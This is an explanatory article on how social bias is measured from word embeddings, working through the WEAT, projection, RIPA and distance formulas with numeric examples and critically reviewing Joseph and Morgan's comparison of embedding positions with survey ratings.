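# Word-embedding bias measures: does what is measured matter more than how it is measured?

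## How is social bias read off word vectors, and what has to be chosen?

Word-embedding bias measures estimate, from text alone, how strongly writers link kinds of people with social qualities, such as nurses with women or thugs with badness. They use word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The many measures proposed since 2016 differ in the text they start from, the words they use and the arithmetic they apply. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared a range of these measures with survey answers and concluded that "what we measure is more important than how we measure it".

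### From text to vectors

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists proposed this idea, called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

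A program can make the same guess by counting. Here is how often three context words occur near "cherry", "digital" and "information" in Wikipedia, in Jurafsky and Martin's figures:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. One multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

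cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For "digital" and "information" this gives (5 × 5 + 1,683 × 3,982 + 1,670 × 3,325) divided by about 2,371 × 5,188, which is 0.996. For "cherry" and "information" it gives 0.018. A value of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Without the division, a common word would look similar to almost everything, because frequent words have large counts and therefore long vectors.

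The embeddings used in bias research are more compact than a table of counts. Word2vec, a popular algorithm, starts by giving every word random numbers. It then goes through the text, shifting each word's vector towards the vectors of nearby words and away from those of words picked at random. Two words with similar neighbours get similar shifts and end up close together, even if they rarely appear side by side. The result is typically a few hundred numbers per word, none of which can be interpreted by itself. GloVe, another common algorithm, produces similar vectors from statistics on which words occur together. An embedding model is the set of vectors that one algorithm produces from one body of text.

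### Where the measures came from

The idea of a gender direction goes back to Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They took a word2vec model of Google News text and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". The difference is a vector pointing from "he" towards "she", and they ranked occupations by how far each lay along it. The most extreme occupation at the "she" end was "homemaker", followed by "nurse", and the most extreme at the "he" end were "maestro" and "skipper".

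Closeness to a gendered word would not have been enough to show bias. "Nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also somewhat close to "man", since all three words refer to humans. What suggests bias, on Bolukbasi and colleagues' account, is that the two distances are unequal for a word whose definition has nothing to do with gender. (With "brother" nobody would expect them to be equal.)

Counting how often "nurse" appears next to "male" and "female" would be simpler than using word vectors, but misleading, because writers leave out what readers already expect. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a direct count would make nurses seem more masculine than quarterbacks. Vectors draw on all of a word's neighbours, and in this case at least they place "nurse" on the female side.

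A second line of work came from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words with two buttons while a computer times them. Most are faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the test to embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, such as men's and women's names, by their average similarity to two other sets, such as career words and family words. It reproduced every human association they tried, from the harmless one about flowers and insects to a preference for European American over African American names. They also warned that effect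 sizes do not mean the same thing as in the human test, because the subjects are words rather than people.

Researchers use these measures for two purposes. One is to study a culture through its texts, which is possible even where surveys are not. Jurafsky and Martin describe how embeddings of 1930s text partly reproduce the ethnic stereotypes that participants in a 1933 study expressed. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) connects the gender associations of adjectives with statistics such as the US pay gap. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, scored about 103,000 English words and phrases and found that abstract ones tend to have more masculine associations and concrete ones more feminine associations. The tendency is weak, with an average correlation of −0.17 between masculine association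 and concreteness, but it appeared in all 12 models they tried.

The other use of bias scores is to audit a language system, both to detect a fault and to check whether a repair has worked. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science PhD student in which two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If the search engine relies on an embedding in which computing terms lie closer to male names, it ranks John's page higher. For large language models, auditors have been moving from vectors to prompts. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) attributes this shift partly to prompts being better at predicting what a model does on a task.

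A close match between an embedding and human stereotypes is therefore good news for a sociologist but a problem for an engineer, who wants to remove it.

### Five choices behind one number

Papers divide up the work of measuring a word's gender association, such as that of "nurse", in different ways. Joseph and Morgan describe three steps, while *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) lists a target word, a pair of gendered words and a scoring rule. In full, the measurement requires five decisions.

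The first choice is the embedding model, which supplies the vectors. Word2vec trained on Google News and GloVe trained on a web crawl, for example, give "nurse" entirely different lists of numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on the "she"–"he" line in both models and found a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The choice of model therefore changed the order somewhat, but not dramatically.

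A researcher also has to choose the dimension, the scale of social meaning on which to place "nurse." Gender is one option, but the same vector can be used to place nurses by age, good versus bad, power, or how closely the word is tied to medicine. Joseph and Morgan's own survey covers seventeen dimensions.

An embedding model contains only words, so the researcher has to choose dimension words to mark the two ends of a dimension. Other papers call them seeds, base pairs or attribute words. For "nurse", the simplest pair is "she" and "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred it to "woman" and "man" because the pronouns are frequent and have few other senses, whereas "man" can also mean humankind, serve as an exclamation, or be a verb ("man the station"). A single pair is still unreliable, so many researchers combine several. Guilbeault and Desikan average over five: man/woman, him/her, he/she,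 male/female and boy/girl.

Fourth, a rule called the position formula, scoring rule or word position measure has to turn the vectors into a number. A very simple one subtracts the cosine similarity of "nurse" and "he" from that of "nurse" and "she". If the two similarities were 0.25 and 0.40 (invented figures), "nurse" would score 0.15 towards the female end. Other formulas first merge all the dimension words into one direction, keep the length of the word's vector in the calculation, or count how many of the word's nearest neighbours lean towards each end of the dimension. The sign is also a convention, and Guilbeault and Desikan make masculine positive.

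The remaining choice is the identity terms, the words for kinds of people whose positions the researcher measures. A score of 0.15 for "nurse" means little until one knows what other words score. Guilbeault and Desikan compare gender scores only within a model, since the scales differ from one model to the next. How extreme "nurse" looks also depends on which other words are measured. Among occupations, it is close to the female end. Joseph and Morgan's list of 57 identities has "nurse" alongside "doctor", "surgeon" and "patient", but also "mother", "sister" and "lady", which are female by definition and probably lie closer to that end. In a WEAT, the word can be one member of a group. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of comparing "nurse", "teacher" and "librarian" with "programmer", "engineer" and "scientist", and the result then describes the two groups.

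### Which choices are "what" and which are "how"?

The dimension and the identity terms belong to the "what" in Joseph and Morgan's claim. They determine which belief is measured, such as how feminine people think nurses are or how powerful they think senators are. The embedding model and the position formula belong to the "how". Switching formulas is meant to change only how that belief is measured.

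That works well for the publicly available models that Joseph and Morgan compared. It works less well for a historian, because replacing text from the 1930s with text from today changes whose beliefs are being studied. The model is then also part of what is measured.

Dimension words belong partly to what is measured and partly to how it is measured. In Joseph and Morgan's notation, they are part of the instrument, along with the model and the formula. This is defensible because a researcher picks them to represent a dimension already in mind. But they are also the only thing that specifies the dimension in the embedding. Replacing "she" and "he" with "mother" and "father" may make the scale pick up something about parenthood, and replacing them with first names may make it pick up age or ethnicity. At some point, changing the words changes what is measured, and that point can't be identified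 from the arithmetic.

### Bias scores and survey agreement

Any of these choices can matter in two ways that are easily confused. It can change the bias score of a single word, such as "nurse", or it can change how well the scores for a whole set of words match what people tell researchers. Joseph and Morgan tested the second effect.

Their survey relies largely on the semantic differential, which the psychologist Charles Osgood and others developed in the 1950s. Respondents see a word and mark where it belongs between two opposites, such as warm and cold or soft and hard. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) recounts that psychologists found that ratings of hundreds of items on dozens of such scales can be reduced, with little loss, to three underlying dimensions: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive). Joseph and Morgan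 gave each dimension a slider. The Evaluation slider ran from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", and the Potency slider from "powerless, little" to "powerful, big". The gender slider ran from "Always male" through "Equally male or female" to "Always female". Fifteen people rated each identity, and the average of their answers is its survey position. For race and institutions, respondents instead answered questions such as what percentage of nurses they think are Black, or how far thinking about nurses leads to thinking about medicine.

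The two ends of a slider define a dimension for a survey respondent much as dimension words define it for an embedding, so it is natural to compare the two. For each dimension, Joseph and Morgan compute the Pearson correlation between the average ratings of all the identities and their positions in the embedding. The correlation is 1 when the points fall on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. They call this accuracy, but "survey agreement" is more exact because the ratings reflect what people believe about identities such as nurses, and those beliefs may be wrong.

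Earlier papers had used other benchmarks. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers per occupation whether it was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and found a rank correlation of 0.51 between these ratings and the embedding. Caliskan and colleagues compared the embedding's gender associations for 50 occupations with official figures on women's share of the workforce in each, and found a correlation of 0.90. The first benchmark measures stereotypes and the second measures employment, so comparing the two correlations doesn't show which embedding or formula is better.

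A Pearson correlation does not depend on the scores' units or where zero lies, so survey agreement would stay exactly the same if a new formula doubled every score or added 0.1 to all of them. Yet adding 0.1 could move a word from the male side to the female side, and doubling could make an embedding look twice as biased to an auditor who reads the raw numbers. Scores can also hold steady from one formula to another and match the survey badly under both. Du and colleagues, who point out that bias is an abstract concept that researchers can only infer, test whether scores stay consistent when the formula, the words or the random starting numbers change, without using a survey. A finding of that kind need not contradict Joseph and Morgan's, even when one reports that the formula matters a great deal and the other that it hardly matters.

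## How do the position formulas differ, and when must they agree?

Most position formulas either compare how similar a word is to the two ends of a dimension or measure how far it lies along a line from one end to the other. If all vectors have length 1 and both formulas use the same dimension words, they give the same measurement on different scales, so comparing them with survey results can't show that one is better. Some other formulas can rank the same words differently.

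Four invented vectors are enough to show both cases. They have two numbers each instead of a few hundred:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| he | (0.8, 0.6) |
| she | (0.6, 0.8) |
| engineer | (1, 0) |
| judge | (0.96, 0.28) |

Each vector has length 1 (for "judge", 0.96² + 0.28² = 1). In the formulas below, w is the word being measured, and A and B are the sets of dimension words at the two ends, here just "he" and "she" respectively. A positive score means the word leans towards "he".

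### Comparing similarities

The WEAT-style association is the simplest formula:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Caliskan and colleagues introduced this formula as part of their test. Joseph and Morgan use it by itself as a position formula and credit it to Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018). That paper, *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, presents an algorithm that searches an embedding for biased associations without a list of groups to look for.

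The score is a word's cosine with "he" minus its cosine with "she". "Engineer" has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, so it scores 0.200. "Judge" has cosines of 0.936 and 0.8, so it scores 0.136. "Judge" scores lower even though it is more similar to "he" than "engineer" is, because its similarity to "she" is higher by a larger amount.

Caliskan and colleagues compared occupations with employment figures using a variant called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which divides s(w) by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the dimension words. The score then depends on how cleanly the two sets of cosines separate as well as on the size of the gap. With one dimension word at each end, this variant is useless because the standard deviation is always half the gap, so "engineer" and "judge" both score exactly 2. Caliskan and colleagues used eight words at each end.

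### Measuring along a direction

A direction projection turns the dimension words into one vector, d, and then scores each word against it. If the formula ignores vector length, the score for a word with vector w is cos(w, d).

With one pair of dimension words, d is the difference between their vectors. Here "he" minus "she" is (0.2, −0.2), which has length 0.283. The cosine with this vector is 0.707 for "engineer" and 0.481 for "judge". With several pairs, a researcher has to decide how to combine the differences.

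Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, take their average:

m = mean of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over all pairs

They built a dimension of affluence this way from 42 pairs of rough opposites, such as rich/poor and luxury/cheap. In their sports example, golf and tennis fall on the rich side and boxing on the poor side. Baseball is nearly at right angles to the dimension, which means it has no strong class association.

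Bolukbasi and colleagues combine ten gender pairs with principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They needed some way of combining pairs because the differences are not parallel. "Grandmother" minus "grandfather", for instance, is affected by the verb in "to grandfather a regulation". The ordinary version of the method starts by subtracting the average of all the vectors. Applied to the differences, that would remove exactly what the gender pairs have in common. The algorithm that Bolukbasi and colleagues specify instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two words. The result is the vector g of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

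(g · (a₁ − b₁))² + (g · (a₂ − b₂))² + …

A word's score is then cos(w, g). Because of the squares, g and −g do equally well, so the researcher has to choose which direction is positive.

The same paper also defines DirectBias, a summary score for a whole embedding. In its basic form, it averages |cos(w, g)| over words that ought to be neutral. The score was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News model. Taking absolute values stops male and female leanings from cancelling out, but it hides which way any word leans.

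The relational inner product association (RIPA) comes from Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. It uses the same kind of direction, but leaves the word's vector at its original length:

RIPA(w) = w · g

The score can range from −|w| to |w|. In a word2vec model that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, "nurse" averages −1.047 over ten gender pairs (negative means female), which is below the minimum possible cosine of −1.

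Their reason for keeping the length is that word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table of statistics on which words occur together, and it is dot products, not cosines, that recover the entries of that table. Suppose the compression lost nothing and the direction came from a single pair, x and y. For the version of word2vec they study, RIPA would then be

RIPA(w) = K × log( p(w | x) / p(w | y) )

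Here p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and K depends on the model and the pair but not on w. A score of 0 for "nurse" would mean that the word is as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman". In practice this holds only approximately, because the compression loses some information. None of the other formulas relates so directly to the text.

### Distances and neighbours

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compare distances. They average the vectors at each end of the dimension, giving Ā and B̄, and measure how far the word is from each average in a straight line:

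G(w) = |w − B̄| − |w − Ā|

"Engineer" is 0.8944 from "she" and 0.6325 from "he", so its score is the difference, 0.262. "Judge" is 0.6325 from "she" and 0.3578 from "he", so it scores 0.275 and is the more masculine word by this formula.

(Readers of the original paper should watch the sign. Garg and colleagues describe the score as the distance for women minus the distance for men, and write that a negative value means a closer association with men. But a word with a smaller distance to women's words is closer to women.)

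Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, instead count how many of a profession's nearest neighbours in the embedding are stereotypically male words. They needed a new measure because they were examining repaired embeddings. One common repair removes the gender direction from every neutral word, which makes the word's projection zero, so the projection cannot reveal whether any bias is left. A count of neighbours can still show that "nurse" sits among other stereotypically female words. However, the measure also depends on the projection, because Gonen and Goldberg use the gender direction of the original embedding to approximate each word's bias.

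Joseph and Morgan did not include the neighbour count in their comparison. They classify the other formulas as follows:

| Formula | Score | Ignores the word's length? | Needs paired words? | Handles more than two groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT-style association | mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b) | yes | no | yes |
| Projection on the mean difference | cos(w, m) | yes | yes | no |
| Projection on a principal component | cos(w, g) | yes | yes | no |
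| RIPA | w · g | no | yes | no |
| Difference of distances | \|w − B̄\| − \|w − Ā\| | yes, after scaling to length 1 | no | yes |

They also tried two hybrids that keep RIPA's final step but replace the principal component with the direction specified by Kozlowski and colleagues or Garg and colleagues.

### Why two of the formulas are the same

The WEAT-style association is 0.200 for "engineer" and 0.136 for "judge", while the projection on the mean difference is 0.707 and 0.481. Under both formulas, "judge" gets 68% of the score of "engineer", and this match is not a coincidence of the example.

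When every vector has length 1, the cosine of two vectors is just their dot product. The average of a word's dot products with several vectors equals its dot product with their average. The WEAT-style association can therefore be rewritten:

s(w) = w · Ā − w · B̄ = w · (Ā − B̄)

Swinger and colleagues write the WEAT in this form. The mean difference vector m is the same thing as Ā − B̄, because it makes no difference whether one subtracts first and then averages or averages first and then subtracts. To project w on m, one divides w · m by the length of m. So:

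s(w) = |m| × cos(w, m)

The length of m is the same for every word. In the example it is 0.283, and 0.283 × 0.707 = 0.200.

The two formulas therefore differ only in their units, and must have the same survey agreement for any survey, list of identity terms and embedding model, provided that the vectors have length 1 and the dimension words are the same. For a two-ended dimension such as gender, Joseph and Morgan therefore include the same formula twice under different names, given how they define it. The two results match because of algebra, so the match is not evidence about whether the choice of formula matters in general.

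The raw scores can lead to different comparisons across dimensions or models, because |m| varies between them. It is small when the average vectors at the two ends are close together. Suppose |m| is 0.3 for one dimension and 0.6 for another, and a word has a projection of 0.2 on both. Its WEAT-style scores are then 0.06 and 0.12. An auditor using projections would report equal bias on the two dimensions, while one using WEAT-style scores would report twice as much on the second.

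The derivation also shows that a plain mean doesn't depend on how the words are paired. If "rich" is paired with "impoverished" instead of "poor", and "poor" with another word on the list, Ā and B̄ don't change. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by re-pairing their affluence words at random, and found that the correlation with their survey was on average only marginally lower. They also tried averaging each side first, a method they call "mathematically distinct" from their own because it averages vectors before taking a cosine. It would be distinct if their own method took a cosine for each pair and then averaged the cosines. That amounts to scaling every pair's difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a pair of near neighbours counts as much as a pair far apart. The identity with the WEAT-style association would then hold only approximately, but it is exact for the plain mean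 that their main text describes.

### What breaks the identity

RIPA depends on vector length, unlike the WEAT-style score. If the vector for "judge" were twice as long, (1.92, 0.56), its cosines and WEAT-style score would stay the same, but its RIPA would double from 0.481 to 0.962, overtaking "engineer" at 0.707. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider length informative, and cite evidence that a vector's squared length is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. Someone who wants to know only how a word leans, regardless of how common it is, may prefer a measure that ignores length.

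The lengths of the dimension words can also affect the direction. If "he" were twice as long, "he" minus "she" would be (1, 0.4) instead of (0.2, −0.2). Even with cosines, "judge" would then score 0.995 and "engineer" 0.928. To keep the identity, one has to scale both the word being measured and the dimension words to length 1, and scale the dimension words before subtracting them.

The bias direction can be either the mean of the word-pair differences or their principal component. With a single pair, the two directions are the same. With several, they can differ because the principal component depends on squares, which give long differences extra weight. For example, if two pairs have differences (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), their mean points in the direction (1, 0.5), but their principal component is (1, 0), the same as if the second pair were left out. A word at (1, 0) then scores 1 on the principal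 component and 0.894 on the mean, while a word at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and 0.984, so the two methods rank the words in opposite orders.

How often this happens depends on how well the pairs agree. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one component explained most of the variation among their ten gender pairs, which suggests that the two directions are close for gender. They need not be close for a dimension with less uniform pairs.

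**Distances in place of similarities.** The reversal in the example comes from a missing square. For a word of length 1, the squared distance to Ā is 1 + |Ā|² − 2(w · Ā). Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives

|w − B̄|² − |w − Ā|² = 2s(w) + |B̄|² − |Ā|²

This is twice the WEAT-style association plus a constant, so the two would have the same correlation with any survey. It gives 0.400 for "engineer" and 0.272 for "judge", double their earlier scores.

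But Garg and colleagues subtract the distances themselves. A difference of squares equals the difference times the sum, so their score is the expression above divided by the sum of the two distances. That sum is 1.527 for "engineer" and 0.990 for "judge", which is close to both pronouns. Dividing by the smaller sum puts "judge" ahead of "engineer". The formula therefore gives extra weight to words that are close to the dimension words overall, whichever end they are closer to.

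The example exaggerates this. If each end has one dimension word and all the cosines lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the distances range only from about 1.10 to 1.34. Two words on the same side can then swap places only if the lower WEAT-style score is at least about four fifths of the higher one.

Gender measures usually have two ends, but Joseph and Morgan's survey question about race has five categories. In an earlier version of their paper, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) note that race is multidimensional and that black/white is only one of several meaningful pairs.

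Formulas that need pairs require a workaround when there are more than two groups. Joseph and Morgan treat White as the default, measure every other group against it, and measure White against Black. For institutions, the default is family, which they measure against politics. The two formulas that handle several groups can instead compare each group with all the others. With three groups, Garg and colleagues score a word for one group by subtracting its distance to that group from its average distance to the other two. The same occupation can then rank high for more than one group, as "mason" did.

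The choice of comparison can change the sign of a score. Suppose a word has an average cosine of 0.30 with White dimension words, 0.25 with Black ones and 0.10 with Asian ones. Its score for Black is −0.05 when compared with the White default, but +0.05 when compared with the average of the other two groups (0.20).

When no natural pairs exist, a researcher using RIPA must also choose which words to pair. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) warns that this choice can change the scores significantly. For gender, it computes RIPA for every possible pair of a feminine and a masculine word, and reports the minimum, median and maximum.

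### The full WEAT describes two sets of words

The formulas so far give each word a position. The complete WEAT instead compares two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, such as eight men's names and eight women's names. Its test statistic adds up the per-word associations:

S = sum of s(x) over X − sum of s(y) over Y

The effect size replaces the sums with averages and divides by the spread:

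d = (mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for these names, with career words as A and family words as B. The maximum is 2 (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016, an earlier version of the paper). A test reaches it when all the words in X share one association and all the words in Y share a different one.

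A large effect size therefore means that the two sets are well separated, which can happen even if the gap between them is tiny. With "engineer" as the only word in X and "judge" as the only word in Y, the gap is 0.064 and the standard deviation is 0.032, so the effect size is 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it is always 2 or −2 with one word in each set. The effect size also doesn't show that both words lean towards "he". *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) notes that the effect size is undefined if all the target words have the same association, because the standard deviation is then zero.

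Even with large sets, the same result may arise because men's names are close to career words, because women's names are close to family words, or both. For this reason, Swinger and colleagues break the statistic into associations between single groups of names and words.

Caliskan and colleagues use a permutation test to judge whether a result could be chance. They consider every way of dividing the target words into two equal sets, of which there are 12,870 for sixteen names. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the real one. The paper describes permuting the attribute words, but its formula divides the target words. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that the test checks whether random groupings of the same words produce large effects too.

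With very small sets, the p-value depends on whether ties count. The formula counts only divisions with a larger S than the observed one, while the text also counts those with an equal S. "Engineer" and "judge" can be divided in two ways, so the formula gives p = 0 and the text gives p = 0.5, both with an effect size of 2. With sixteen names, the difference is negligible. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes more generally that a large effect size does not guarantee greater statistical significance. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), a nonsignificant result doesn't show that a stereotype is absent.

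Swinger and colleagues test significance by randomly rotating the vectors of ordinary words 10,000 times, leaving the names in place, and checking how often associations as strong as the real ones appear. This tests whether names and words are associated more strongly than chance would produce, unlike the permutation test, which checks whether the division into two sets matters.

Replacing s(w) with the projection on the mean difference would change neither the effect size nor the permutation p-value, because the factor |m| cancels out of the effect size and does not change the order of the divisions used to compute the p-value. But a whole test gives only one effect size and one p-value, so neither can be correlated with survey ratings of individual identities. Joseph and Morgan needed a separate position for "nurse", "thug" and every other identity on their list, so they used only the per-word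 part of the test.

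## What did the comparison with survey data test and find?

Joseph and Morgan found an average correlation of 0.32 between embedding positions and survey ratings. The agreement depended most on which dimension was measured and hardly at all on the formula used to calculate positions. There is good evidence that agreement varies widely between dimensions, but weaker evidence that what researchers measure generally matters more than how they measure it, partly because a poor choice of embedding model or dimension words could also lower agreement considerably.

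### The survey

Joseph and Morgan assembled 57 identities, mostly in groups of six. Five groups come from institutions, such as "judge", "lawyer" and "witness" from law. Three groups cover gender, age, and race or ethnicity, and another consists of negative labels such as "thug" and "jerk". They added the last three words, "principal", "scientist" and "coach", at random. Because some embedding models have no vectors for two-word phrases, they excluded "police officer" and analyzed the other 56 identities.

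The researchers kept only words that are common on Twitter or Wikipedia, and excluded words such as "suspect" that are mainly verbs. Agreement with the survey data is therefore probably higher than it would be for rarer or more ambiguous identities. Some of the words they kept are still ambiguous, such as "minor" and "patient", which are also adjectives, because these embedding models give each spelling a single vector.

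The 247 respondents were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rated four identities on seventeen dimensions:

- Evaluation, Potency and Activity
- age and gender
- five racial or ethnic categories (White, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern and Black)
- seven institutions (family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education and religion)

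On average, for example, respondents thought that 42.4% of thugs are Black. The only identity with a higher figure was "criminal", at 47.3%.

Joseph and Morgan also used three earlier sets of ratings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected gender ratings of occupations, Agarwal and colleagues had studied the personality traits that people associate with nationalities and occupations, and Smith-Lovin and Robinson had collected ratings of several hundred identities on Evaluation, Potency and Activity.

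| Source of ratings | Identities | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Morgan | 56 | 17 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 287 | gender |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 195 | five personality traits |
| Smith-Lovin and Robinson | 654 | Evaluation, Potency, Activity |

On the three dimensions that both surveys cover, most of Joseph and Morgan's averages are close to Smith-Lovin and Robinson's. Fifteen ratings per identity therefore seem to give fairly stable results, at least on those dimensions.

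### The regression

Joseph and Morgan used twelve publicly available embedding models. Eight are GloVe models, two come from fastText (a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words), and one is the word2vec model trained on Google News. The twelfth, Numberbatch, combines word vectors with ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. The models represent each word with 50 to 300 numbers.

The researchers took the dimension words from three sources: the labels on the survey's sliders, in some cases those labels extended with a thesaurus, and word lists from earlier papers where those papers had published them. They then applied the five published formulas and two hybrids.

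Each combination of an embedding model, a set of dimension words, a formula and a dimension gives one correlation with the survey. A linear regression estimates how much each option raises or lowers that correlation when the other choices stay the same:

agreement ≈ baseline + model effect + word-set effect + formula effect + dimension effect

The baseline combines a fastText model trained on a web crawl, Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender words, Garg and colleagues' difference of distances, and the politics dimension. It only sets the zero point for the coefficients, so it doesn't matter that nobody would measure politics with gender words. If another embedding model had a coefficient of −0.2, using it instead of the fastText model would lower the expected correlation from, say, 0.5 to 0.3.

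### What changed the agreement

The average correlation of 0.32 covers all combinations and all four sets of ratings. In their abstract, Joseph and Morgan describe the biases in embeddings as closely mirroring survey data on average. That is generous, because a correlation of 0.32 means that a straight line accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings (0.32² ≈ 0.10). But the average includes combinations that a careful researcher would avoid.

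The confidence interval around the average is narrow, from 0.31 to 0.33, because there are so many combinations. But the combinations reuse the same identities and ratings, so the interval doesn't show how much the result might change with other identities. For a single correlation of 0.32 across 56 identities, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.54.

The four choices had very different effects:

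| Choice | Effect on survey agreement |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | up to 0.35 lower than the baseline |
| Dimension words | small, except that the survey's own gender words lowered it by about 0.5 |
| Position formula | marginal |
| Dimension | up to about 0.8 lower than for politics (read from a chart, so approximate) |

Part of the loss of agreement with the survey comes from using very short vectors. In Joseph and Morgan's chart, the model with the lowest agreement is a GloVe model of Twitter with only 50 numbers per word. Models with 300 numbers per word differ less from one another, so a researcher can avoid some of the loss by choosing one of them, without knowing anything about the survey.

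Joseph and Morgan called taking the dimension words from the survey's slider labels a "terrible choice" for gender, even though it seems the obvious way to match the survey. The same approach caused no comparable loss on the other dimensions.

**Position formula.** Even RIPA, which Joseph and Morgan regard as the most scientifically appealing approach, made little difference. Formulas that compare each racial group with all the others did slightly better than those that need a default group. The WEAT-style association and the projection on the mean difference are algebraically equivalent for gender, age, Evaluation, Potency and Activity (see the previous section), so any gap between them must come from race and institutions, where they use different comparison groups.

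Among the dimensions, institutions had the highest average agreement between embeddings and survey responses, with medicine highest of all. Gender was close behind, but agreement was low for age and the racial categories, and lowest for "Latino". Of the three affective dimensions, Evaluation and Potency had higher agreement than Activity. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, a dimension whose average correlation is 0.8 lower than that of politics can average at most about 0.2. For such a dimension, embedding positions are a very poor guide to what respondents believe.

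These differences largely follow how far apart the identities are in the survey ratings, which depends partly on which identities the researchers chose.

### Does the regression support the general claim?

The coefficients show how far apart the options are, but not how much of the overall variation each choice explains. Suppose eleven of twelve embedding models perform equally well and one is 0.35 worse. The standard deviation across the models is then about 0.10. If six models are 0.35 worse than the other six, the standard deviation is 0.175, even though the gap between best and worst is the same. Adding one very bad model would widen the gap but would not affect researchers who use the good ones.

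A proper comparison of the choices would require calculating how much of the variation in agreement each one accounts for. Joseph and Morgan report coefficients instead, but their paper's public repository, *embedding impressions*, contains the data and code others could use to do this calculation.

The number of options also affects the comparison, because the study has about twenty dimensions but only seven formulas, and the best and worst of twenty tend to be further apart than the best and worst of seven. If the effects followed a normal distribution with the same spread for both choices, the gap between best and worst would be about 1.4 times as large for the dimensions as for the formulas. That is far too little to explain the difference between a marginal effect and one of about 0.8, so the conclusion that the dimension matters more than the formula holds for the options tested.

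It is less clear how much the dimension matters compared with the dimension words, because each set of words belongs to a particular dimension or family of dimensions. Joseph and Morgan's chart includes six sets for gender, but only one each for age, Potency and Activity. When a dimension has only one set, its low agreement could be due to the dimension or to the words, and no regression can separate the two. Age, for example, might show much higher agreement with different words. The finding that dimension words have a limited effect therefore comes mainly from gender and, to a lesser extent, from race and Evaluation. Yet one of the gender sets lowered agreement by 0.5.

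The regression also assumes that the effects add up, so that a good embedding model helps equally on every dimension. The same model would then always come first, but nine of the twelve models had the highest correlation on at least one dimension. Some of this could be chance, especially if the leading models are close together. But Numberbatch was the only model with consistently high correlations for age, so the choice of model matters more for studying age stereotypes than its average effect suggests.

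A new formula changes only the embedding positions, and it usually has much in common with the old one. Moving from gender to medicine replaces both the positions and the survey ratings, so we would expect the correlation to change more. But someone who wants to study gender stereotypes can't switch to medicine to get better agreement. The relevant effects for them are those of the embedding model and the dimension words, which can reach 0.35 and 0.5 respectively.

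Some of the formulas compared are equivalent or nearly so, which limits how different their results could be. Joseph and Morgan did not include the full WEAT effect size. They also left out supervised methods, which learn from human ratings of some words how to place others, because researchers don't always have such ratings.

Supervised methods can improve predictions considerably. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, combined dimension words with human ratings to predict properties such as the size and danger of objects and the formality of language. This worked markedly better than dimension words alone, especially where those had worked badly. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) combined language-based vectors with word ratings from laboratory studies to predict implicit attitudes, and obtained substantially higher correlations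 than existing methods. Neither study tested survey beliefs about identities, but both suggest that the formula could matter more in a wider comparison that included supervised methods.

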